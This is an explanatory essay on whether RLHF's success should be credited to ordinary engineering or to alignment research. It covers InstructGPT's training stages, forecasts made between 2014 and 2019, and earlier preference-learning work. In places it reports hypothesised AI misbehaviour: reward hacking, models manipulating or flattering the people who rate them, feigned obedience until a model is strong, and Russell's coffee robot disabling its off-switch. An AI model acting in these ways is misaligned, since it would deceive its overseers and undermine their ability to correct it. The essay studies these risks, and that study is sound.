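# Whether the success of RLHF credits ordinary engineering or dedicated alignment research

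## What RLHF is and what the dispute over credit is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers concerned about AI safety applied the method to deep learning and then to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By 2023 it had become a routine part of product engineering.

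People draw two opposite conclusions from that history. AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), called RLHF "a huge success story for alignment" in its newsletter. In the comments under the online forum post *Alignment is not that hard*, the poster argued in April 2025 that RLHF penalises harmful conduct, so a model trained this way would have no reason to take over the world, and that the worry that it might only feign obedience is an engineering problem. A newsletter and a forum post are weak evidence, but they illustrate the two positions clearly. One is that a small field of worried researchers solved an important problem, and the other is that any company selling a chatbot would have had to solve it anyway.

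### Why a base model does not do as it is told

Developers first train a language model to predict how a passage of text continues, using text from websites and books. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest part of training and produces a base model. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-3, in 2020 and sold access to it.

In January 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told reporters what was wrong with GPT-3 using the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports him saying that the model might digress into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), the model might instead write more requests of the same form, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. Both replies make sense as predictions.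 On a web page, such a request may well appear in a list of essay topics, where the most likely next line is another topic.

Later and stronger base models behave in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but the base model had no steady tendency to answer with it. Users of GPT-3 could often get an answer by wording the prompt so that the answer was the natural continuation, but they had to learn how to do this.

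Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that language models can fail to do what users want because they are trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They called the training objective "misaligned" and added that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what a user wants.

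### The three stages

Their paper describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Lambert treats its training recipe as the canonical one. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The Moon landing request shows what each stage does.

The work begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model further to imitate example answers. A contractor reads the request and writes a good reply, perhaps two sentences in words that a small child knows. OpenAI assembled about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations of this kind and trained GPT-3 on them. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, as in pretraining, but every passage is now a request followed by a proper answer. A model trained on enough of these will usually answer the Moon question instead of extending the list, though the answer may still be dull or pitched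 at an adult.

The next step is to train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes three replies to the Moon request. One explains rocket thrust, one digresses into the phases of the Moon, and one tells the child that people flew there and walked around. A contractor ranks them, which is easier than writing a good reply from scratch. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and trained the reward model on them. Given a request and a reply, the reward model outputs a single number, which is higher the more the contractors would probably like the reply.

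In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to raise that number. It writes a reply to the Moon request, the reward model scores the reply, and a general-purpose algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is repeated over many prompts. OpenAI used about 31,000, none of them labelled by people, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments. Lambert contrasts this with the first stage, in which imitation teaches the model which word to write next in text close to the examples it has seen. RLHF is based on scores for whole replies, and it also teaches the model what to avoid. The trained model can give replies that no contractor ever wrote.

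InstructGPT's reply, as Leike reported it to Axios, was that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back so everyone could see them.

Two features of this procedure matter for the argument over credit. First, the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model that trains against it too hard will find replies that score well but that people do not like, so developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. Second, the feedback comes from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Fitting a model to those people's stated preferences falls well short of giving it human values.

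### Research, engineering and the skeptics' claim

People do dedicated alignment research mainly to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because they expect that to become hard, or dangerous to get wrong. Ordinary engineering is work to make a product useful and reliable, which developers would do without any special concern about AI risk. The definitions have to depend on purpose because the activity can look identical; for example, a contractor who ranks three replies about the Moon does the same thing in either case.

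Ouyang and colleagues drew the same line. In a footnote, they conceded that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. Those companies, they wrote, want good performance on their own particular use, whereas the InstructGPT work aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. They credited the paper to OpenAI's Alignment team. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented InstructGPT as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product.

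An outsider may reasonably question whether the difference in purpose matters when the result is a better product for the company. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient critical of the field, complains that alignment researchers are solving the old problem "of building a product that people will pay for". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical method for deployed systems, and calls for a critical look at how the two roles relate. Because RLHF has both roles, both camps can claim it without getting any fact wrong.

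Skeptics claim that normal AI development will solve alignment as problems arise, so a separate research field is unnecessary. This claim has a stronger and a weaker version, and people switch between them.

According to the strong version, there was never a problem, because models would have done what people asked as soon as they were capable enough. This is hard to defend as a claim about language models around 2020. GPT-3 was capable, but customers could see that it did not reliably do what they asked. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that until 2021 nobody could have thought of releasing something like ChatGPT to the general public, more because models tended to repeat offensive stereotypes than because they lacked ability. Some people who hold the strong version, however, are talking about the possibility that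 a future system far more capable than people might pursue ends that nobody wanted. GPT-3's failures are very little evidence for or against that.

According to the weak version, there was a problem, but normal development would have fixed it. This claim deserves to be taken much more seriously than the strong version. If a company sells access to a model that answers questions with more questions, its customers will complain, and it will have every reason to fix the model. Results from Ouyang and colleagues also support the claim. RLHF made their models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and it took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. A commercial team would have welcomed such an improvement, but it is unclear whether one would have found it, or how soon, because nobody could have known the result before someone did the work.

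Skeptics usually also want to conclude that because companies would have fixed this problem, they will fix the next one too. That inference depends on how closely the next problem resembles the Moon landing reply, where users see the failure within seconds and it costs the seller money. A failure that looks like success to the user doesn't create the same pressure to fix it.

### Four questions about credit

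The dispute over credit involves four separate questions, each requiring its own kind of evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

The question of *origin* is who developed the method and why. The evidence includes papers, team names and the developers' own accounts, though accounts written afterwards tend to flatter their authors. Developers can also have more than one motive. The InstructGPT paper recommends RLHF both as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems and as good value for OpenAI's customers.

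*Replaceability* is the question of whether others would have done the same work, and when. Almost any useful technique is found eventually, so a yes alone is nearly worthless. What matters is how much later others would have done it, and whether they would have developed RLHF or a rougher method that worked well enough. The evidence is indirect: who else was working on similar ideas, what they lacked, and how fast they moved once the method was public.

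The question of *contribution* is how much of a model's good behaviour is due to RLHF rather than to pretraining or to cheaper methods such as supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI described the InstructGPT training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. That figure can be read both ways, because pretraining supplied nearly everything the model knew, but customers struggled to get at that knowledge without the small amount of further training. Comparing RLHF with the cheaper methods is harder. Lambert, who has built several open models with RLHF and related techniques, recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed RLHF and said that imitating good answers was enough. He thinks the evidence has gone against them. He also counts RLHF as only one part of what developers now do to a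 model after pretraining, so a good answer from a chatbot in 2026 is weaker evidence for the method than a good answer from InstructGPT was.

The question of *reach* is whether the success of RLHF bears on the problem that alignment researchers set out to solve. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They claimed that it provided a feedback loop, in which work on present models shows which techniques hold up. Narayanan and colleagues answer the last two questions firmly, one in RLHF's favor and the other against it. They credit RLHF with largely ending the toxic outputs that used to reach unsuspecting users, and with creating a multi-billion-dollar industry by doing so. But they would have no confidence in it, or in any similar technique, against catastrophic risks until there are fundamental breakthroughs.

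These questions can also have conflicting answers outside AI. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in the north-east of England killed 92 people, and a society formed to prevent such accidents asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. In 1815 he produced a lamp whose flame, enclosed in fine metal gauze, did not ignite the gas in the mine. The Davy lamp's origin was scientific work done for the sake of safety. But it does badly on replaceability, because George Stephenson, a colliery engine-wright with little schooling, tested his own safety lamp underground that same autumn. Its contribution is hard to measure, because explosions continued, in part because owners now sent men into gassy seams they had previously avoided, and much of the improvement in mine safety came from better ventilation. Its reach was limited to one way of igniting gas, and it did nothing about falling roofs or flooding.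 Some facts in this history therefore support giving Davy credit, while others support the view that the mining industry could have managed without him.

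## What skeptics and alignment researchers predicted before RLHF reached products, 2014–2019

Between 2014 and 2019, before anyone knew how RLHF would turn out, several skeptics and alignment researchers recorded their expectations, a few of them with numbers. They were arguing about machines more capable than people, and hardly any of them had a chatbot in mind, so we can check only part of what each of them said against the history of RLHF.

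### Values that nobody could write down

Skeptics were answering a worry best known from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom argued that programmers would find it extremely hard to put human values into a machine. People understand each other when they use a word such as "happiness" because they share so much background, which a programmer would have to spell out in terms a computer can use. Mistakes would matter because a capable machine pursues the goal it has, which may not be the one its makers meant. For example, a machine whose goal was to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins.

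Bostrom thought such a machine might notice the mistake and understand exactly what its makers had meant, yet have no reason to care. It might also behave well while it was weak, because cooperation would serve its goals until it could achieve them by force.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued along similar lines for years. In a 2016 research agenda, he and his colleagues named two main obstacles (Taylor et al., 2016). The first was specifying the right kind of objective, and the second was designing systems that avoid undesirable behaviour even when the objective doesn't match what the designers intended. One of their open questions was how to train reinforcement learners to take actions that intelligent overseers can meaningfully assess. By 2016, then, MIRI's researchers had gone beyond warning that hand-written values would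 fail and had listed human assessment of a machine's actions as an unsolved problem.

RLHF does not require anyone to write down what people want, because its reward model learns from people's rankings. This counts against any forecast that a usable approximation of what people want would first require a deep theory. It has no bearing on Bostrom's other point, that a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else.

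### Christiano's proposal to train on approval

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, shared the worry but drew a more practical conclusion. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2015), he proposed having a person score the machine's actions and training the machine to earn high scores.

The scheme uses two learning algorithms. The first proposes an action, and about 99% of the time the machine carries it out. The rest of the time, the second algorithm decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other assistants built the same way. Training pushes the first algorithm towards actions the operator would score highly if she reviewed them.

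Christiano stressed that this was "code we could literally write today", which he thought unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improved. He thought it more tractable than other direct approaches to the problem. He also expected it to perform poorly in most domains at first, and thought a working version might have nothing in common with the original. His motive is clear from the grant record. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, for a project on human oversight. According to the project summary, autonomous systems could be dangerous if they pursue an incorrect or incomplete goal.

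Christiano was equally definite about where the scheme could fail. It would work only if the machine could explain its proposals well enough for a person to tell good ones from bad, the operator and her assistants could judge them as well as the machine could, and the machine did not learn to raise its scores by corrupting the judging. As systems became more sophisticated, he warned, they "may find unintended ways to cause the user to express approval". An operator can correct a trick once she has seen it, but for some problems even a few failures are too many. He had already dropped one safeguard, a less intelligent filter that checked the algorithms' output before the operator relied on it, because the more intelligent algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter.

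Of all the forecasts from before 2020, Christiano's comes closest to what OpenAI eventually sold. InstructGPT differs in its details, since a reward model replaces the operator and no algorithm raises challenges. The forecast is unusual because Christiano went on to help build what he had described.

Other alignment researchers saw limits to such methods. Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that any solution that does not scale together with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap". They hoped that agents trained in this way could help people evaluate the next generation of agents. Yudkowsky doubted that training for a behaviour produces that behaviour. He complained that Christiano reasoned as though it did, and thought the result would mostly conform, with strange departures. A chatbot's good behaviour in ordinary use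 is weak evidence against his view, because the departures might appear only in situations unlike anything in training.

### Too early to work on

In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, a republished interview from February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might become serious in hundreds of years. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to committees on the subject if he did not have to serve on them.

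In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, Ng wrote that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came through supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce labelled examples. His remark makes it a little more plausible that, without alignment researchers, a commercial laboratory whose language model didn't follow instructions would have tried supervised learning first and reinforcement learning later, or not at all.

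The economist Robin Hanson gave a more careful version of the skeptics' case in 2019 to AI Impacts, a research group interviewing people relatively relaxed about AI risk. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, Hanson expected gradual progress, with human-level AI perhaps centuries away, and wanted about a hundred people to monitor the problem. He thought more effort would mostly be wasted until researchers had a concrete design to work on, and that the public would learn to ignore the subject if confident predictions of doom failed to come true.

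Christiano's 2015 proposal resembles the way a commercial product was trained seven years later. This counts against Hanson, whose view implied that alignment work from 2015 would produce very little. He could fairly answer that the proposal was useful because it relied on existing learning algorithms, and so nearly met his own condition.

### Pinker on machines that understand requests

The psychologist Steven Pinker went further than Ng and called the scenarios about misread goals "self-refuting". In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted in spring 2018 from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that these scenarios depend on people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He wrote that they also depend on a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple instruction. He argued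 that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so engineers would not have to remember to add it. He expected AI to develop like any other technology, with engineers testing it before use and adjusting it constantly "for efficacy and safety".

GPT-3 was a partial test of this view. It knew enough to answer the Moon landing request but did not reliably do so without further training. Pinker gave the explanation in his own essay when he argued that intelligent machines need not crave power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom believed the same. If they are right, a machine can understand a request without being disposed to fulfil it.

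Pinker's trust in testing and adjustment proved more accurate, at least for failures that customers could see. He was less reliable about what laboratories were trying to do. He knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across most tasks, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both publicly stated that aim.

### The argument between LeCun, Russell and Bengio

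On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because human evolution tied intelligence to dominance. Intelligence alone, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They argued that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve, and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun thus assumed that people could set a machine's goals, which Bostrom thought very difficult.

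LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an unusually frank argument followed. Ben Pace preserved it in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and The Next Web covered it on 10 October 2019 in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person, the plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and compared the scenario to building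 cars without brakes. Zador thought disabling the person was a possible solution but an unnatural one, since people would retaliate.

LeCun then made his most specific prediction, that autonomous AI systems "will need to have a trainable part in their objective" so that their handlers could teach them to behave without reprogramming them. He wrote that there should be an easy way to do this "through simple interaction", much as people educate children. He deserves credit for this, because a reward model is a trainable part of an objective and ranking replies is a simple interaction. He said he had been making the point in talks for several years. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were working on AI safety, had already published a method of this kind in 2017, before he wrote this. LeCun did not say who would supply the trainable part, and his prediction fits what alignment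 researchers were building, so it is not evidence that they were unnecessary.

His other prediction was that people would change a machine's objectives whenever bad effects emerged. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell answered that this proved his own point, because a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and had found out only after deploying it to billions of people. The example fits both readings, since it shows that companies correct objectives but can do so years after the harm. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, added that more powerful systems make errors more harmful and leave less time to react.

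Some of what LeCun's critics said applies to RLHF more directly than the coffee robot example does. LeCun suggested that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally capable machines could do it, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those another model produces. Bengio pointed out that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that a model optimised against a fixed one collapses onto a narrow range of outputs. RLHF has a closely related weakness, which is why developers limit how far training moves the language model from its starting point. Russell recommended avoiding reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the learner "will learn how to manipulate the human". Companies later went against this advice on a very large scale, which tested his prediction.

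When questioned, the skeptics conceded more than they had in their article. Zador agreed that value alignment was important and "not a solved problem". LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, but he denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident and expected developers to fix problems as they surfaced. He also thought the discussion was premature, saying in the same thread that without even the beginning of a design for autonomous machines, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

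Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, was more optimistic than Russell but still called alignment a research challenge. She expected progress from combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning, whereas the InstructGPT method used only machine learning. Bengio thought it was not too early to start work on the problem. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of fixing it and that Russell would not.

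### Optimists inside the safety field

Some safety researchers also accepted the weak version of the skeptics' claim, that normal development would fix the problem. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave the clearest figure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from 6 August 2019, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to humanity's distant future) did not intervene further.

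Shah called his 90% figure extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. It covers only extinction from AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, not misuse or other catastrophes. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) broadened the claim by shortening it to a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe".

Shah's main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually. Systems would fail in smaller ways before they could kill everyone, and researchers would learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness research, which grew a great deal once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He also expected systems to become easier to understand as they became more capable, because they would come to use human concepts. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI instead advanced in a sudden jump, but he was far less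 confident in that number than in his others.

He thought the likely point of disagreement was whether researchers would actually solve the problems or apply a quick patch and redeploy. One reader of his newsletter thought machine learning had a strong culture of "apply random fixes until something looks like it works". RLHF could support either of them. It removed a failure that everyone could see, but Leike and colleagues had already called anything that does not scale a stopgap.

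Shah also said that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems by default could change his mind. RLHF seems to be such a case, but an imperfect one, because his 90% estimate is for a world in which longtermists do nothing more, and Christiano, who told AI Impacts that he was "acting from some longtermerist perspective", helped develop the method. The episode therefore shows that somebody dealt with GPT-3's failure to follow instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers without longtermist concerns would have done so.

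Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, gave his own interview a week later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, but warned that he had more or less made the number up. He gave about two-to-one odds that a non-trivial problem existed. Even if it did, he thought ordinary effort might cope with it, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might refuse to build machines that would destroy what they value.

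He still thought the field was needed. He estimated that concerted work might cut the 10% to 5%, and that one more researcher could plausibly contribute a thousandth of that reduction. That would improve the value of the whole future by one part in 20,000, which he called a good deal. He expected to learn most from watching whether stronger systems would act nice in order to betray people later, and whether they would exploit knowledge that their overseers lacked.

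Adam Gleave, another researcher in the series, also expected the AI community to solve safety problems eventually. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said it was not yet paying enough attention to safe and reliable systems. He wanted several technical problems solved before AGI, including how to get information about what people want. RLHF addresses this problem directly. Shah worried less about this than about how to make a system try to do what people want, and whether a model is trying is harder to judge from its polite replies.

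### What RLHF could test

| Who and when | Prediction | What RLHF could confirm or refute | What it could not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human values are extremely hard to specify, and a machine may understand them without caring | Whether developers can get a usable approximation without writing values down | Whether a highly capable machine would behave well only while it was weak |
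| Ng, 2015–2016 | It is too early to work on dangerous AI | Whether early work could produce anything useful | How far off dangerous machines are |
| Christiano, 2015 | Training on human approval is the most tractable direct approach, but stronger systems may manipulate the judge | Whether the approach works with existing algorithms, and whether models win approval they do not deserve | Whether people can judge machines far more capable than themselves |
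| Taylor et al., 2016 | Wrong objectives and their unintended consequences are major obstacles | Whether people can usefully assess what a reinforcement learner does | Whether a powerful system stays safe when its objective is wrong |
| Pinker, 2018 | Understanding intentions comes with intelligence, and engineers will test and adjust | Whether capable models follow requests without special training | Whether testing catches failures that testers cannot recognise |
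| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | Machines will have no drive to dominate; LeCun adds that developers will train objectives and correct them | Whether trainable objectives work and companies fix visible failures | Whether correction comes in time when the first failure is catastrophic |
| Russell, 2019 | Reinforcement learners with fixed objectives will manipulate people | Whether chatbots learn to flatter or mislead the people who rate them | Whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off |
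| Bengio, 2019 | Learned objectives are biased and break down when a model optimises against them | Whether language models exploit errors in reward models | Whether future systems could defeat every attempt to set their objectives |
| Hanson, 2019 | Most effort is wasted until there is a concrete design | Whether work from before 2019 paid off | Whether work on more distant problems will pay off |
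| Shah, 2019 | Roughly 90% chance of no extinction from adversarial AI without more longtermist work | Whether AI researchers repair visible problems in a lasting way | What would have happened without longtermists, and the extinction risk itself |
| Christiano, 2019 | Misalignment costs about 10% of the future's expected value, and ordinary effort may be enough | Whether simple human oversight holds up on present models | Whether it holds up once models can hide what they know |

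## Earlier work on human feedback and the 2017 experiment

Academic researchers were training machines on people's judgements well before Christiano proposed his approval scheme in 2015. Most of them wanted to get around the practical difficulty of writing a reward function for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the formula that calculates that reward. In a video game the score will do, but nobody knows what formula to write for a robot that should scramble an egg.

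### Scoring an agent's actions with two keys

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) replaced the formula with a person. This trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wrote that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn a task, which is unacceptable where bad attempts are expensive or dangerous. A self-driving car, for instance, should not learn by crashing into barriers. People who know a task can shorten the learning, and Knox and Stone wanted them to be able to teach without knowing how to program. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for the work. Knox and Stone were concerned with expense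 and accidents during training, and they did not discuss capable machines that pursue the wrong goal.

Earlier researchers had used a person's approval directly as an agent's reward, as with Cobot, a software character in an online chat world. Knox and Stone instead trained a model to predict how a human trainer would score each possible action in each situation. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score, so it can keep acting on the trainer's views after the trainer has left. This model serves much the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF.

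Unlike RLHF, TAMER has no stage of reinforcement learning on the predicted scores. Knox and Stone thought such a stage would be unnecessary computation, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key. By 2013 they had tried it anyway. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an article that builds on their method, describes VI-TAMER, a version whose agent tries to maximize the total predicted human reward over the long run.

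Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The next-best method in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five lines at that point. Some algorithms that learned without people eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines, but only after about 3,000 games. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The car acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread the credit from each of the trainer's key presses over the car's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. In both tasks at least a quarter of the trainers could not program.

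### Comparing whole attempts

Other researchers dropped scores and asked only which of two attempts was better, an approach they called preference-based reinforcement learning. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) starts from the complaint that experts usually have to do a lot of hand-tuning to design a numerical reward.

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, expanded the complaint into four problems:

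- An agent can collect the reward without doing the job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer sees any.
- A reward often has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and designers find it hard to balance the two.
- Some outcomes, such as a patient's death during cancer treatment, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms.
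- A designer with several aims may not know how much of one to give up for another.

Wirth and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others, for the vacuum cleaner problem, known as reward hacking. So the academic and safety literatures had begun to mix by 2017. But Wirth and colleagues presented their field mainly as a way to bring reinforcement learning to more tasks and to people without technical expertise.

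The methods they surveyed differ in what they learn from a choice. In 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues assumed that a person has some ideal behaviour in mind and tends to prefer the attempt closer to it. Their program kept a probability for each candidate behaviour and revised the probabilities after every choice. The same year, Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues had an agent try each available action from a situation, observe the outcomes, and learn to rank the actions. They derived the preferences from computed values of the outcomes, so no person had to judge them.

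Riad Akrour and colleagues came closest to RLHF in papers between 2011 and 2014. Their program used a person's choices to learn a function that scores each attempt. It then searched for behaviour with a high score, asked the person to compare a new attempt with the best so far, and used the answer to correct the function. The score was a weighted sum of a few features of the attempt, which limited what the function could represent.

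These methods worked on small problems. Wirth and colleagues report that typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to master classic exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart, and that most researchers derived those preferences from a known score instead of asking people. Some projects were more ambitious. One team taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. Wirth and Fürnkranz trained a chess program on the marks that annotators leave beside good and bad moves, although their best results required 2.12 million preferences and 15 features chosen in advance. In 2012 Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues applied preference learning to human dialogue, using preferences derived from numerical ratings. This is modest evidence that researchers without safety concerns could have thought of using preferences for conversation.

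### The statistics of paired comparison

The mathematics for turning choices into scores is much older than any of these programs. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for estimating how highly people value each item in a set, using only their choices between pairs. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed closely related rules in their work on how people respond to stimuli and choose among options. Arpad Elo developed a system for rating chess players from the results of their games. In its common version, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. The ratings are useful because they make it possible to forecast, from a few games, how a player will do against opponents they have never met.

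### How the 2017 method works

In June 2017 three researchers at OpenAI and three at DeepMind combined these ideas with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) presented a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. A person cannot show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, for example, but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

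Asking a person to score everything would have been far too expensive, since an agent of this kind may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, which they called a reward predictor, to stand in for the person. With the backflip as the example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The simulated robot moves, at first at random, and the software cuts its movements into clips of one to two seconds.
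2. The software chooses pairs of clips to show. It keeps several reward predictors, usually three, each trained on a different random sample of the choices so far, and favours pairs on which they disagree.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.
4. The software adjusts the reward predictors so that the clips people chose receive higher totals than the clips they rejected.
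5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn more predicted reward, which produces new clips.

These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps judging new behaviour as the robot improves.

The fourth step uses Bradley and Terry's formula. The predictor gives a reward to each moment of a clip. Let *a* be the total for clip A and *b* the total for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

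P(A preferred) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between the totals matters. Choices therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the rewards, and the researchers rescaled them to a standard range.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to what the person actually chose. For one pair of clips it is

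loss = −[*m* × log P(A preferred) + (1 − *m*) × log P(B preferred)]

where log is the natural logarithm, and *m* is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. The full loss adds this up over all the stored comparisons.

An invented example shows the effect of one choice. Suppose the predictor uses only the robot's backward rotation and its height, with starting weights of 0 and 0.5. Rotation adds up to 2 in clip A and 0 in clip B, while height adds up to 1 in clip A and 2 in clip B. The weighted totals are then *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.0, so the predictor gives clip A a 38% chance of being chosen. The person wants a backflip and chooses A, which makes the loss −log 0.378, or about 0.97.

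The correction to each weight is the learning rate, here 0.1, times the predictor's error, 1 − 0.378 = 0.622, times the difference between the clips on that feature. The weight on rotation rises by 0.1 × 0.622 × 2 to about 0.124, and the weight on height falls by 0.1 × 0.622 × 1 to about 0.438. The totals become *a* = 0.687 and *b* = 0.876, the predicted chance for A rises to 45%, and the loss falls to 0.79. The update also changes the totals of clips that nobody has judged. For example, the total for a clip with rotation 3 and height 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. A real predictor has thousands of weights and learns its own features, but it generalises in the same way from a small number of human choices to a great deal of behaviour.

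Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken answer cannot force a large correction to the reward model.

### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the real reward from the agents and blacked out the score on the game screens. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and instructions on what to prefer, then typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the team trained some agents on the real reward and others on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with more real reward.

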